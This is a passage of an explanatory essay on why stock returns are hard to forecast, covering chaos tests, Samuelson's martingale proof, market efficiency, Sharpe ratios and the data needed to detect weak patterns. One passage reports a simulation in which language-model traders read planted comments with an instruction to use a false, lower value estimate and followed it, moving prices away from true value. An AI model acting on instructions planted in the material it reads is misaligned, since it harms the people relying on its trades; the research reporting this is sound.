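The laser was also an unusually easy case. Smith (1993), in *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*, found the series very predictable and saw little evidence in the 1,000 readings that small initial errors grew quickly. One of Smith's methods tracked the pulses well from four readings but missed the next collapse. The training data contained only two collapses.

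The currency part of the competition provides weaker evidence. Tech Monitor reported that Xiru Zhang and Jim Hutchinson, of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, had the best exchange-rate forecasts and also won on the computer-generated series. But finishing first does not show that they beat a forecast of no change. The comparison with the laser series is also imperfect because not all competitors attempted both. Wan, for example, did not try the network on exchange rates.

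The computer-generated series gives weak evidence about the effect of dimension. It was chaotic, like the logistic map, but had many more dimensions, and it was a hundred times as long as the laser series. Wan's first results on it were not encouraging, though Wan had too little time and computing power to draw a firm conclusion.

A later competition was devoted entirely to finance. Entrants had 80,000 minutes of trading data from which to forecast the price of cotton futures (contracts to buy or sell cotton at a later date) two hours and one day ahead. Drossu and Obradovic found that some entries were less accurate than very simple forecasts would have been.

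One of these simple forecasts, that the price would stay the same, had a normalized error of 0.075. That is equivalent to an R² of 99.4% on the price level, the same as for the coin-toss walk. But past price changes were correlated with later ones only over very short periods.

### The search for chaos in stock returns

The success with the laser raised the possibility that the stock market, too, was a simple chaotic system that only looked random. Farmer and his colleague Norman Packard had reason to be optimistic, because in the late 1970s and early 1980s their group in Santa Cruz, California, had forecast where a roulette ball would land. One of them tapped a switch hidden in a shoe each time the ball passed, and a hidden computer used these timings in a physical model of the ball's motion. According to Complexity Explorer, the group made some money, but not a lot. A roulette ball obeys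 Newton's laws, and a few numbers describe its motion, but nobody has a comparable model of a market.

Farmer and Packard later helped found the Prediction Company to forecast financial markets, and it did well enough for a large Swiss bank to buy it. The sale is some evidence that its staff found patterns worth trading on, but not evidence of chaos, because a trading firm can also profit from weak statistical patterns in a noisy series.

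Researchers can look for chaos more directly by measuring a series' correlation dimension. They take short sequences of successive returns, treat each sequence as a point in space, and count how many pairs of points lie within a given distance of each other. Doubling the distance doubles the count if the points lie along a line (dimension 1) and quadruples it if they lie on a surface (dimension 2). They then repeat the measurement with longer sequences. The dimension keeps rising with sequence length for random data but levels off for a simple deterministic system.

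The test can easily mislead, especially when researchers apply it to prices instead of returns. Successive prices are nearly equal, so the points crowd around a diagonal line. *Linear and Nonlinear Time Series* calculates that the points from a random walk can lie so close to this line that they appear to have only one dimension. A price that moves entirely at random can then look like the output of a very simple system.

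One safeguard is to compare the series with artificial copies of it. A computer breaks the series down into waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. This preserves the linear correlations of the original but removes any nonlinear relationship between the values. If the original and the copies give the same test result, the test has detected only linear structure. If the results differ, the series has some nonlinear structure, but not necessarily chaos. Alternating calm and turbulent periods could also cause the difference, because shifting the waves removes that pattern too.

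From the 1980s onward, economists applied these and related tests to stock returns. They found nonlinear structure, meaning that returns depend on one another even where their linear correlation is close to zero. Most of this dependence was in the size of the moves, since turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. They did not find convincing evidence that a simple chaotic system generates returns, let alone one that could be used to predict whether the next return will be positive or negative.

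## How trading removes what can be forecast

The size of a return depends on past returns, but its direction hardly does. Competition between traders accounts for much of this difference. Someone who can tell that a share will rise tomorrow buys it today, which raises today's price. A forecast that the price will move sharply tomorrow, in either direction, gives no reason to prefer buying the share to selling it, so the pattern in the size of returns can persist.

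### Samuelson's proof

Paul Samuelson made this idea precise in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015). Consider a contract that pays an unknown amount $X$ on a fixed date, and let $I_t$ stand for everything traders know on day $t$. The key assumption is that the price always equals the expected payoff given that knowledge:

$$P_t = E[X \mid I_t]$$

Tomorrow's price will depend on tomorrow's news, so nobody knows it yet. But traders can work out its average:

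$$E[P_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[E[X \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\big] = E[X \mid I_t] = P_t$$

The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations, under which today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess is today's best guess. Anyone who expects to revise a forecast upward tomorrow should revise it now, so the expected price change is zero.

Shares in the drug company from the previous section cost 80 dollars today and will be worth 100 if its trial succeeds and 50 if it fails. Suppose an interim report next week is equally likely to raise the chance of success from 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%. The shares will then trade at 90 or 70 dollars, which average to today's price of 80.

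The expected price change is zero whatever happened before, so successive changes are uncorrelated, though Samuelson points out that they are not necessarily independent. The expected change is also zero for anyone who knows less than the traders, such as a forecaster with only past prices. This is because if the expected change is zero in every situation the traders can distinguish, it averages to zero over any group of those situations.

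The proof covers only the contract's price, so the price of wheat itself can still be quite predictable. Suppose wheat costs 7 dollars a bushel after a bad harvest, its normal price is 5 dollars, and the gap tends to halve every month. Everyone expects wheat to cost 6 dollars next month and 5.50 the month after. A futures contract for delivery in two months therefore costs 5.50 today, and if all goes as expected it will still cost 5.50 next month, even though wheat will have fallen by a dollar. Traders cannot remove the expected fall in the wheat price, because nobody can deliver next season's wheat today.

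Samuelson extended the theorem to prices that rise by a constant average percentage per period, which suits shares better. But the theorem still assumes that prices equal expected payoffs, and he warned in the same paper that axioms alone never yield empirical results.

### A contract on a biased coin

A coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, is

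$$\frac{h+1}{n+2} = \frac{10}{11}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Now consider a contract that pays one dollar if the eleventh toss is heads. Before the tenth toss it is worth 10/11 of a dollar, or about 91 cents. If the tenth toss is heads, the value rises to 11/12, and if it is tails, the value drops to 10/12. The average is

$$\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{11}{12} + \frac{1}{11}\cdot\frac{10}{12} = \frac{120}{132} = \frac{10}{11}$$

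The coin is highly predictable, but buying the contract earns nothing on average, because the price already includes what the nine heads revealed.

Even the direction of the price change is predictable here. The contract gains value ten times out of eleven, but each gain is about 0.8 cents and the rare loss is about 7.6 cents. A model that always predicted a rise would be right 91% of the time and make no money, so a high hit rate on its own is weak evidence of skill. The table in the previous section, which linked R² to the share of correct directions, assumed normally distributed returns, and this contract's returns are far from normal.

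### "Anti-inductive" markets

The nine heads come from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Induction means expecting past regularities to continue. Yudkowsky claims that an investor who earns more than the going rate for a given level of risk must know something that others don't, because otherwise those others would bid up the price until the extra return was gone. He offered "anti-inductive" as a stronger warning than "efficient".

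A commenter called behemoth objected that the market's beliefs cannot change a coin's bias, and that the relevant question is what a contract on the coin should cost. The right price is ten elevenths of a dollar, which is what Laplace's rule gives, and the buyer makes no profit. Yudkowsky replied that the coin was a humorous exaggeration, meant to show what the world would be like if most physical systems behaved like market prices.

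Samuelson's theorem does not imply that a share which has risen is now likely to fall, though the word "anti-inductive" can suggest this. Another commenter, Mike Blume, made the same point with a 100-dollar share that has a 99% chance of reaching 101 dollars tomorrow. If the price is fair, there must also be a 1% chance that it drops to 1 dollar.

Belief in a trend might strengthen it, because if many traders expect a price to keep rising, they buy and push it up further. One argument is that this buying stops, and the trend ends, once everyone who holds the belief has bought. But that may take months, and an early buyer can profit in the meantime.

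Some patterns persist even when everyone knows about them. A commenter called dankane gave the example of two shares of Google stock, which always have nearly the same price. A pattern disappears only if someone can make money by trading on it, so a pattern smaller than the cost of buying and selling can also persist.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram is more skeptical. He writes in *A New Kind of Science* that, beyond certain simple situations, it is hard to see what feedback would systematically remove predictable elements from prices. The feedback is easy to describe for simple patterns, where traders buy before an expected rise. His doubt is reasonable for complicated patterns, because traders can only remove a pattern they have found and believe in.

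### Efficient markets and risk

The efficient market hypothesis states that prices reflect all available information. In a 1970 review, the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three versions, in which the available information is past prices (the weak form), all public information (the semi-strong form), or private information as well (the strong form). The weak form, which assumes the least, is the one that applies to forecasts from past prices.

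Returns can be predictable in an efficient market, because the reward for bearing risk can change over time. Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, worked this out for an economy of identical consumers. The price of a share satisfies

$$P_t\,u'(c_t) = \beta\,E\big[(P_{t+1}+D_{t+1})\,u'(c_{t+1}) \mid I_t\big]$$

where $D$ is the dividend, $u'(c)$ is the value of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes $c$, and $\beta$ is a discount for waiting. If $u'$ never changes, there are no dividends and waiting costs nothing, the equation reduces to Samuelson's martingale. Otherwise, money counts for more in bad times, when people have less of it.

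Suppose a share will be worth 110 dollars in a good year and 90 dollars in a bad one, with equal odds and no interest. If people value a dollar in the bad year 1.5 times as much as one in the good year, the price is

$$\frac{1 \times 110 + 1.5 \times 90}{1 + 1.5} = 98 \text{ dollars}$$

and the expected return is about 2%. In a calmer period the factor might be only 1.1. The price would then be about 99.50 dollars and the expected return 0.5%. A forecaster who can measure how anxious investors are could predict this difference. But the extra 1.5% isn't free money, since it comes with losses at the worst time.

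Risk premiums usually change slowly, so they add almost nothing to what a forecaster can predict over a day, but they can add a good deal over several years.

Market efficiency is hard to test. To show that a trading rule earns too much, a researcher needs a model of how much it should earn given its risk. If the rule earns more than the model predicts, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which from the returns alone. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

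Summers (1986) complained that when evidence seemed to contradict the efficient market hypothesis, economists always blamed their models of returns and kept the hypothesis, which one of them had called the best established empirical fact in economics. They did this when closed-end funds, which hold other companies' shares, often traded for less than those shares were worth, and when some trading rules based on earnings announcements made money. The complaint is fair, but this defence of the hypothesis has limits, because it is hard to think of a risk that would justify a monthly R² of 30% in forecasting returns.

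Samuelson later suggested that the stock market is "micro efficient" but "macro inefficient", meaning that traders price individual companies relative to each other better than they price the market as a whole. *One Simple Test of Samuelson's Dictum for the Stock Market* supports this to some extent, using the US companies in a standard database that had survived since 1926. Survivors are an unusual group, so the test is weak evidence about companies in general. The idea is plausible because a trader who thinks one bank is overpriced can sell its shares and buy another bank's, but there is no similar substitute for the whole market. Many economists also think the market as a whole moves more than news about dividends can justify.

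### Paying for research

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that markets cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of research by trading on it, so everyone would stop doing research. Prices would then reflect less information, and research would become profitable again. The market settles where the profit from research just covers its cost.

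A fund that manages a billion dollars and spends 10 million a year on analysts and data needs to earn an extra 1% a year to break even. If the patterns it trades on earn less than that, it should stop looking for them, and the patterns will persist. So some predictability must remain in equilibrium, but there is no reason to expect an outsider with free price data to profit from it.

Cheaper analysis can make prices more informative for some investors and less informative for others. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors with limited resources who can either analyze public records or gather private observations. Better AI makes analyzing public records more rewarding, so investors gather less private information and less of it reaches the price. At the same time, investors who cannot do sophisticated analysis themselves can benefit from it through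 prices. In an experiment with neural networks trading in an artificial market, wider adoption of advanced networks made the price a better predictor for limited investors and a worse one for advanced investors. Wider adoption also cut the benefit of upgrading by 44%, which is consistent with Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that a tool is worth less to the next investor when more investors already have it.

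In 2004, Andrew Lo, the economist who rejected the random walk with MacKinlay, proposed that market efficiency varies over time. In his adaptive markets hypothesis, traders resemble species competing for food. They learn by trial and error, copy what works, and leave if they lose too much money. A profitable pattern attracts traders until there is too little profit for them all, and it may return after they have gone. As evidence, Lo measured the correlation between successive monthly US stock returns in moving five-year windows since 1871. The correlation rose and fell over the decades rather than shrinking steadily toward zero.

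*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that AI hedge funds did better than their peers at first, but that their advantage declined, even among the early adopters. The returns from trading on many patterns also shrink after researchers publish them. Lo's view fits this history better than the claim that markets are always efficient, but it is harder to refute because it is compatible with patterns that fade, last or return. It also gives no figure for how much predictability to expect.

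### How much reward a given R² implies

A rough figure does follow from the Sharpe ratio. The first section gave Campbell and Thompson's formula for the increase in an investor's average return, and the derivation behind it shows how the reward per unit of risk depends on R². Write the excess return as

$$r = \mu + x + e$$

where $\mu$ is its long-run average, $x$ is the part of the signal that varies around that average, and $e$ is the noise. Let $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ be the variances of $x$ and $e$. An investor who does not know $x$ faces both as risk, so the squared Sharpe ratio is

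$$S^2 = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

An investor who knows $x$ expects a return of $\mu + x$ and faces only the noise. In a given month the squared Sharpe ratio is $(\mu + x)^2/\sigma_e^2$. A negative forecast is as useful as a positive one, because the investor can bet on a fall. Averaging over all values of $x$ removes the cross term and leaves

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma_x^2}{\sigma_e^2} = \frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

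Dividing the top and bottom by the total variance gives the right-hand side, since R² is the share of that variance due to $x$.

Take a market with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The squared monthly ratio is 0.16/12, or 0.0133. With a monthly R² of 0.5% it becomes

$$\frac{0.0133 + 0.005}{0.995} = 0.0184$$

Multiplying by 12 and taking the square root gives an annual ratio of about 0.47.

| Monthly R² | Annual Sharpe ratio |
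|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.5% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.53 |
| 2% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 1.23 |

These figures are based on the average squared ratio over many months. The ratio for the portfolio's whole history is slightly lower. At an R² of 10%, it would be nearer 1.1 if the signal were normally distributed.

Over shorter periods, an even lower R² is enough. The hypothetical daily signal from the first section, with an R² of about 1%, if traded daily at no cost, would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6, four times the market's.

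Suppose someone reports a monthly R² of 10% from a standard network trained on public prices. That implies a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, or a return about 16% a year above cash at 15% annual volatility. Over twenty years, this would multiply an investment roughly twentyfold relative to cash, compared with about threefold for the market at the same volatility. Anyone with the same data and a free software library could have found the same pattern, and their trades would have moved prices until most of the gain was gone. The reported result is therefore more likely to come from future data leaking into the test than from a real pattern.

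The argument is weaker for patterns that are expensive to find or trade on, or that exist only in small companies' shares, where a large fund cannot invest much. It is also weaker over long periods. Campbell and Thompson point out that the squared Sharpe ratio grows with the length of the period, so a larger R² is believable for annual returns than for monthly ones. For one of their earnings measures, the annual R² was 7.9%, which would raise an investor's average return by about 67%.

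Forecasts with a small R² can still earn enough to cover the cost of research. Campbell and Thompson calculate that a monthly R² of 0.43% adds about 1.7% a year to the return of a fairly cautious investor, before trading costs. By the same calculation, the billion-dollar fund could cover its research costs with an R² of about 0.25%.

### Forecasts that change prices

Unlike a weather forecast, a price forecast affects what it predicts if enough people trade on it. If a trusted model predicts that a 50-dollar share will reach 55 dollars next month, its users will buy until the share costs nearly 55 dollars today. Anyone who buys after them earns almost nothing, even though the prediction was right.

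*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) describes this process with a model in which AI investors trade on overlapping data. A signal fades at a natural rate plus a rate caused by their trading, which is higher if their signals are more alike. With a natural rate of 10% a month, a signal loses half its strength in about seven months. If AI trading adds another 30% a month, it takes less than two. Each investor's predictions may improve while profits from prediction become harder to find. How fast this happens depends on how similar the signals are, and the hedge fund evidence raises some doubt about their similarity because the returns of AI funds moved together less than those of other funds.

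Lo and colleagues at MIT and Harvard tested what happens when many traders use the same language model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), they split each trader's orders into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average over $N$ traders is

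$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. If their mistakes were independent, the mistakes of a thousand traders would nearly cancel out in the average. If the mistakes had a correlation of one half, about half the variance of a single trader's mistake would remain, however many traders there were.

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability had more similar remainders, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

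They then simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders placed random orders, and the rest used the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. Each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between buy and sell orders.

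As AI traders replaced random ones, the price tracked the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini traded most aggressively on any gap, which explains the order. All the traders used the same good information, so they quickly traded away the profit it offered.

In another version, every trader read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high. The average gap between price and true value now grew as the share of AI traders rose, reaching five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price toward the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed and generic.

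The comments included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the traders follow bad instructions. The simulated market also had no traders who ignored the comments and could profit by buying the underpriced asset. In a real market, a shared mistake of this size would be predictable, and traders with a different model would have good reason to trade against it.

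Having several models in a market may protect it less than their number suggests, because one model can come to place most of the orders. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five traders from each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). When they added explanatory text to a layoff announcement, the Mistral traders' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the traders as a group switched from selling to buying. They deliberately kept the price almost fixed, so the experiment does not show whether these changes would have made the price less accurate.

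## How much data a weak pattern needs

Competition tends to remove the large, obvious patterns in returns, so the ones that remain are likely to be weak. A forecaster has to find them in a short record.

### Bias and variance

The first section split a forecast's average squared error into noise and the error from using the wrong function. When a forecaster learns the function from data, the second part splits again. Imagine many forecasters who fit the same kind of model, each to a different sample from the same market. Their fitted functions $\hat{g}$ will differ. If $\bar{g}$ is the average of these functions, then for any given inputs

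$$E[(y-\hat{g})^2] = E[e^2] + (f-\bar{g})^2 + E[(\hat{g}-\bar{g})^2]$$

The last two terms, the squared bias and the variance, make up the estimation error. The squared bias is large if the model is too simple to match the true function even on average. The variance is large if the fit depends heavily on which sample the forecaster got. The historical average has little variance but misses every signal. A large neural network can have almost no bias but high variance.

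Suppose one predictor explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns. Ignoring it gives a forecast a squared bias of 0.005, as a fraction of the return variance. Estimating its coefficient by regression removes the bias but adds a variance of about $1/n$ after $n$ months. The two errors are equal at 200 months, so the predictor starts to improve forecasts only after about 17 years.

Each further coefficient adds another $1/n$. With $k$ predictors, the expected out-of-sample R² is roughly

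$$R^2 - \frac{k}{n}$$

With 600 months of data (50 years), a single predictor with a true R² of 0.5% should have an out-of-sample R² of about 0.3%. For fifteen predictors that together explain the same 0.5%, it should be about −2%, even if every one of them is useful.

A forecaster can reduce the error from noisy estimates by shrinking them toward zero. At 200 months, using the full estimated coefficient and ignoring it each add 0.005 to the expected squared error. Using half the estimate leaves a quarter of the squared bias from ignoring it and a quarter of the variance from using it in full, for a total of 0.0025. Ridge regression shrinks estimates by penalizing large coefficients. But the right amount of shrinkage depends on how strong the signal is, which the forecaster doesn't know.

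### 130 years of months

It takes much longer to establish that the pattern is real. The usual test divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error, the typical size of its estimation error. The resulting t-statistic averages about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nR^2}{1-R^2}}$$

At the 5% level, a result counts as significant if the t-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. To pass that mark in 80% of samples, the t-statistic has to average 2.80. Solving for $n$ with an R² of 0.5% gives

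$$n = 2.80^2 \times \frac{0.995}{0.005} \approx 1{,}560 \text{ months}$$

or 130 years.

| True monthly R² | Months needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,840 | 650 |
| 0.5% | 1,560 | 130 |
| 1% | 780 | 65 |
| 2% | 385 | 32 |
| 5% | 150 | 12 |
| 10% | 71 | 6 |

A pattern with an R² of 10% would show up within six years, but traders would probably have removed most of it by then. Patterns that take a lifetime or more to confirm are the most likely to survive.

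With 50 years of data, the test detects a pattern with a true R² of 0.5% only 41% of the time, and with 20 years, about 20% of the time. A predictor needs an in-sample R² of at least 1.6% to pass the test with 20 years of data, so any detection overstates the pattern's true strength at least threefold.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster tested only one predictor. Someone who tests 100 useless predictors will find about five that pass at the 5% level. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to about 310 years of data.

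Daily data help only if the signal changes quickly. For a predictor that moves slowly, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, the expected daily return is 1/21 of the monthly one, because a month has 21 trading days. The variance of the signal is therefore 21² times smaller, but the variance of the noise is only 21 times smaller. The R² falls by a factor of 21, which cancels the gain from having 21 times as many observations. Detecting a signal that changes every day and has a daily R² of 0.5% would take 1,560 days, or about six years.

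### Estimating the average return

Even the average return is hard to learn. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that the precision of the estimate depends on the number of years the data cover and not on how often the forecaster samples them. The reason is easiest to see with logarithmic returns, which are close to percentage returns when moves are small. Their average over $T$ years is

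$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_k \left(\log P_k - \log P_{k-1}\right) = \frac{\log P_{\text{last}} - \log P_{\text{first}}}{T}$$

Every price between the first and the last cancels out. Daily or hourly prices add nothing to the estimate, however many there are.

If returns are independent with annual volatility $\sigma$, the standard error of their average over $T$ years is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. With 16% volatility, a century of returns gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the average excess return over that century was 6%, the true mean could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. Cutting the standard error to half a point would take 1,024 years of returns. The problem is worse for single shares because a more volatile asset has a less precise average, as *Statistical Properties of the GWN Model Estimates* explains. A share with 40% volatility would need 625 years to reach the same 1.6 points.

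Merton also estimated the risk premium from US data for 1926 to 1978, assuming in turn that it rises in proportion to the market's variance, that it rises in proportion to its volatility, and that it never changes. The estimates averaged 8.3%, 12.0% and 10.4% a year. These differences would matter to anyone planning a pension, yet Merton thought it unlikely that 52 years of returns could rule out any of the three assumptions. His view is consistent with the formula above, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points at the 20% volatility of those years.

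Volatility is much easier to measure, because every move between the first and last price is evidence of how much the price moves. The standard error of an estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the variance, where $n$ is the number of returns. A century of yearly returns gives 14%, and the same century of daily returns gives 0.9%. These figures assume constant volatility. In practice it changes a good deal, but frequent sampling lets a forecaster estimate it over short periods. Frequent sampling has a limit, because a recorded closing price may come from a trade made an hour or more before the close.

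### Why assumptions are necessary

A forecaster also has to assume something about the rule they are looking for. Suppose they note only whether each of the last ten days was up or down. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible patterns, and a rule assigns a forecast of "up" or "down" to each. Suppose the forecaster knows the right answer for 1,000 of them. About 17 million rules agree with those answers, and for any of the 24 remaining patterns, exactly half of those rules forecast a rise. If all these rules are equally likely, no method can get more than half of the remaining patterns right on average.

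This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible functions, every learning method does equally well on inputs it has not seen. In practice some functions are more likely than others, so a method can do well if its assumptions fit the problem. When predicting tomorrow's temperature, it is sensible to assume that similar weather today leads to similar weather tomorrow. There is less reason to expect such a rule for returns, because traders remove the simplest patterns by trading on them.

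Assumptions save even more data when patterns are noisy. Suppose that after each ten-day pattern the market rises either 52% or 48% of the time. By the same calculation as before, a forecaster needs about 4,900 occurrences of a pattern to tell which. For all 1,024 patterns, that takes about five million trading days, or 20,000 years. A forecaster who assumes that only yesterday's direction matters, and that a fall has the opposite effect to a rise, has one number to estimate and needs just under 20 years of data, though that data is wasted if the assumption is wrong.

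A modest-sized neural network could represent all 1,024 tendencies exactly, but a century of daily data contains each pattern only about 25 times. With that data, a learner with no further assumptions would guess a pattern's direction correctly about 58% of the time, so its daily forecasts would be right 50.3% of the time instead of 52%.

### "Forecast collapse"

In *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, Andreoletti (2026) examines the case where there is no signal to find. For a martingale, the best forecast is a flat line at the latest price, so a flexible model cannot beat it.

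The proof compares two extremes. One model multiplies the latest price by a single estimated number, which should come out close to 1. Its expected squared error is barely above the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the excess shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The other model looks up the most similar stretch of past prices and forecasts whatever followed it. That past outcome had noise of its own, independent of the noise to come, so the variances add up to at least

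$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

More data cannot fix this, because the model always copies a single outcome. Averaging the outcomes of the $k$ most similar stretches would lower the excess to about $\sigma^2/k$, so the model would have to average over more than 200 genuinely similar stretches to exploit a signal with an R² of 0.5%.

Andreoletti then tested PatchTST, a forecasting model based on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The data were euro–dollar exchange rates recorded every 30 seconds on 1,159 days from the end of 2020 to July 2025. PatchTST took 451 prices as input and forecast the next 30. Its average squared error was 1.71 times that of the one-number model, and it did worse on 92% of the test days.

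The doubling applies to the look-up model, not to transformers in general. A transformer with more data or stronger penalties on complexity could learn to forecast a flat line, and Andreoletti argues that flexible models approach this forecast as data accumulate. In this experiment, PatchTST had only 811 training examples. The experiment covers one currency pair and one kind of network, so it shows that a flexible model can copy noise at this sample size, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Some models that fit their training data exactly also forecast well, partly because of an effect called double descent.

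### Measuring learnable structure in bits

Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, proposes a measure of how much market structure a learner with limited computing power can extract. It builds on data compression. Imagine sending someone a file that records a series of returns. The file first describes a model $M$ and then lists whatever the model failed to predict, so its length in bits is

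$$L(M) + \sum_t -\log_2 p_M(y_t \mid x_t)$$

where $p_M$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A more elaborate model takes more bits to describe but may shorten the rest of the file. If the best model within a fixed computing budget makes the whole file shorter than a simple benchmark does, the difference measures the learnable structure.

Computing time matters because a simple pattern can still take too long to find. A good encryption program uses a short key to produce numbers that look random. The rule behind them is short, but nobody without the key could recover it in a reasonable time. In a market, the pattern might also disappear during the search.

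Noguer i Alonso considers a market with two hidden states, where an indicator based on credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) identifies the current state 60% of the time. Each observation of the indicator saves 0.029 bits. If describing the larger model takes 50 extra bits, it takes about 1,720 observations to offset them.

For a monthly R² of 0.5%, counting in bits gives nearly the same answer as the significance test. With normally distributed returns, such a pattern saves 0.0036 bits a month. A usual allowance for describing one estimated coefficient is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 5.3 bits for samples of this size. The savings reach that amount after about 1,450 months, or 120 years. Counting in bits is useful for comparing very different models, but it doesn't reduce the data needed to learn a weak pattern.

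The proposal adds a computing budget, and this part is hard to put into practice. Noguer i Alonso suggests using the measure to check backtests, which are trials of trading rules on past data. An annual Sharpe ratio of 3 from daily trading would require at least 0.026 bits of structure a day, so a backtest that reports this ratio must be wrong if the data contain less. But a researcher can only count the bits found by the models tried, and a better model within the same budget might find more, so the count is a minimum when the check needs a maximum. Noguer i Alonso acknowledges that the result also depends on how the researcher represents the data, and the proposal is so far purely theoretical.

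### When the relation changes

These calculations all assume the pattern stays the same for the whole sample. If it doesn't, a longer record reduces the estimate's variance but adds bias from periods when the pattern was different.

Take the predictor with a monthly R² of 0.5% again, and suppose its coefficient switched from $-\beta$ to $\beta$ ten years ago. A regression on the last $n$ months, with $n$ above 120, mixes the two periods, and its estimate averages

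$$\beta\,\frac{120-(n-120)}{n} = \beta\,\frac{240-n}{n}$$

With 20 years of data, the periods cancel and the estimate averages zero. With 50 years, it has the wrong sign.

| Data used | Squared bias | Variance | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 12.5 years | 0.08% | 0.67% | 0.75% |
| 20 years | 0.50% | 0.42% | 0.92% |
| 50 years | 1.28% | 0.17% | 1.45% |
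| None (ignore the predictor) | 0.50% | 0% | 0.50% |

The figures are shares of the variance of returns. No window does better than ignoring the predictor, even though the relation has been stable for ten years and the forecaster can pick the window with hindsight. Shrinking the estimate by the right amount would give a small gain.

Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, study this problem for investors who buy more of the market when their model's forecast is high. When the predictors are independent of each other and equally variable, the average return of this strategy is proportional to

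$$\sum_j \beta_j^{\text{old}}\,\beta_j^{\text{new}}$$

where the old coefficients held during training and the new ones hold when the investor trades. If the new coefficients are unrelated to the old ones, the sum is about zero and the strategy earns nothing. If they have all switched sign, the strategy loses money on average. The squared error rises too. An investor who knew the old coefficient $\beta$ perfectly would be wrong by $2\beta$ after a switch, which costs four times as much as ignoring the predictor.

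To see whether such changes happen, Coqueret and Laguerre regressed US stock market returns on 14 economic indicators and past returns, using a moving window of 15 years. An algorithm that looks for breaks found the clearest one in December 1982 and others in November 1963 and January 2002. These breaks are weaker evidence than they appear, because neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 months, so estimation error alone would make the coefficients drift slowly and appear to pass through distinct periods. The algorithm also found many more breaks when its settings allowed shorter periods. Real changes are plausible, given how much markets and economic policy have changed, but 15-year regressions are too noisy to date them reliably.

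### Thousands of weak patterns

A trader can also look for patterns across thousands of shares at once. The goal is to find alpha, the part of a share's average return that its exposure to the market and other known risks doesn't explain.

Suppose each of 1,000 shares has an alpha of either +3% or −3% a year, and the risk specific to each share is 30% a year and independent of the others. A bet on one share has a Sharpe ratio of only 0.1. But the risks largely cancel in a large portfolio, so a trader who knew every sign would have a Sharpe ratio of

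$$0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 3.2$$

A trader who has to learn the signs of the alphas from five years of returns gets only 59% of them right. The wrong bets cancel most of the right ones, and the Sharpe ratio falls to about 0.56. Betting more on the shares with larger estimates raises it to about 0.69. That is still nearly four-fifths less than a trader who already knew the signs would get, even though every alpha is real and constant.

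Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024), in *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, found such a gap in US stock returns from 1965 to 2020. They estimated each share's alpha over moving windows of 60 months, after allowing for its industry and 16 other characteristics. Only 7.6% of the estimates had a t-statistic beyond ±2, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The best strategies that used only past data had annual Sharpe ratios below 0.7. Da and colleagues estimated that a trader who knew the true alphas would have had an average Sharpe ratio above 4.8.

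Researchers can estimate how much alpha there is in total even when nobody can identify which shares have it. The method squares each share's estimated alpha, scales it by the share's risk and adds up the results. The sum contains the true squared alphas plus noise, and the expected noise is the number of shares divided by the number of months. Subtracting the expected noise leaves an estimate of the total alpha.

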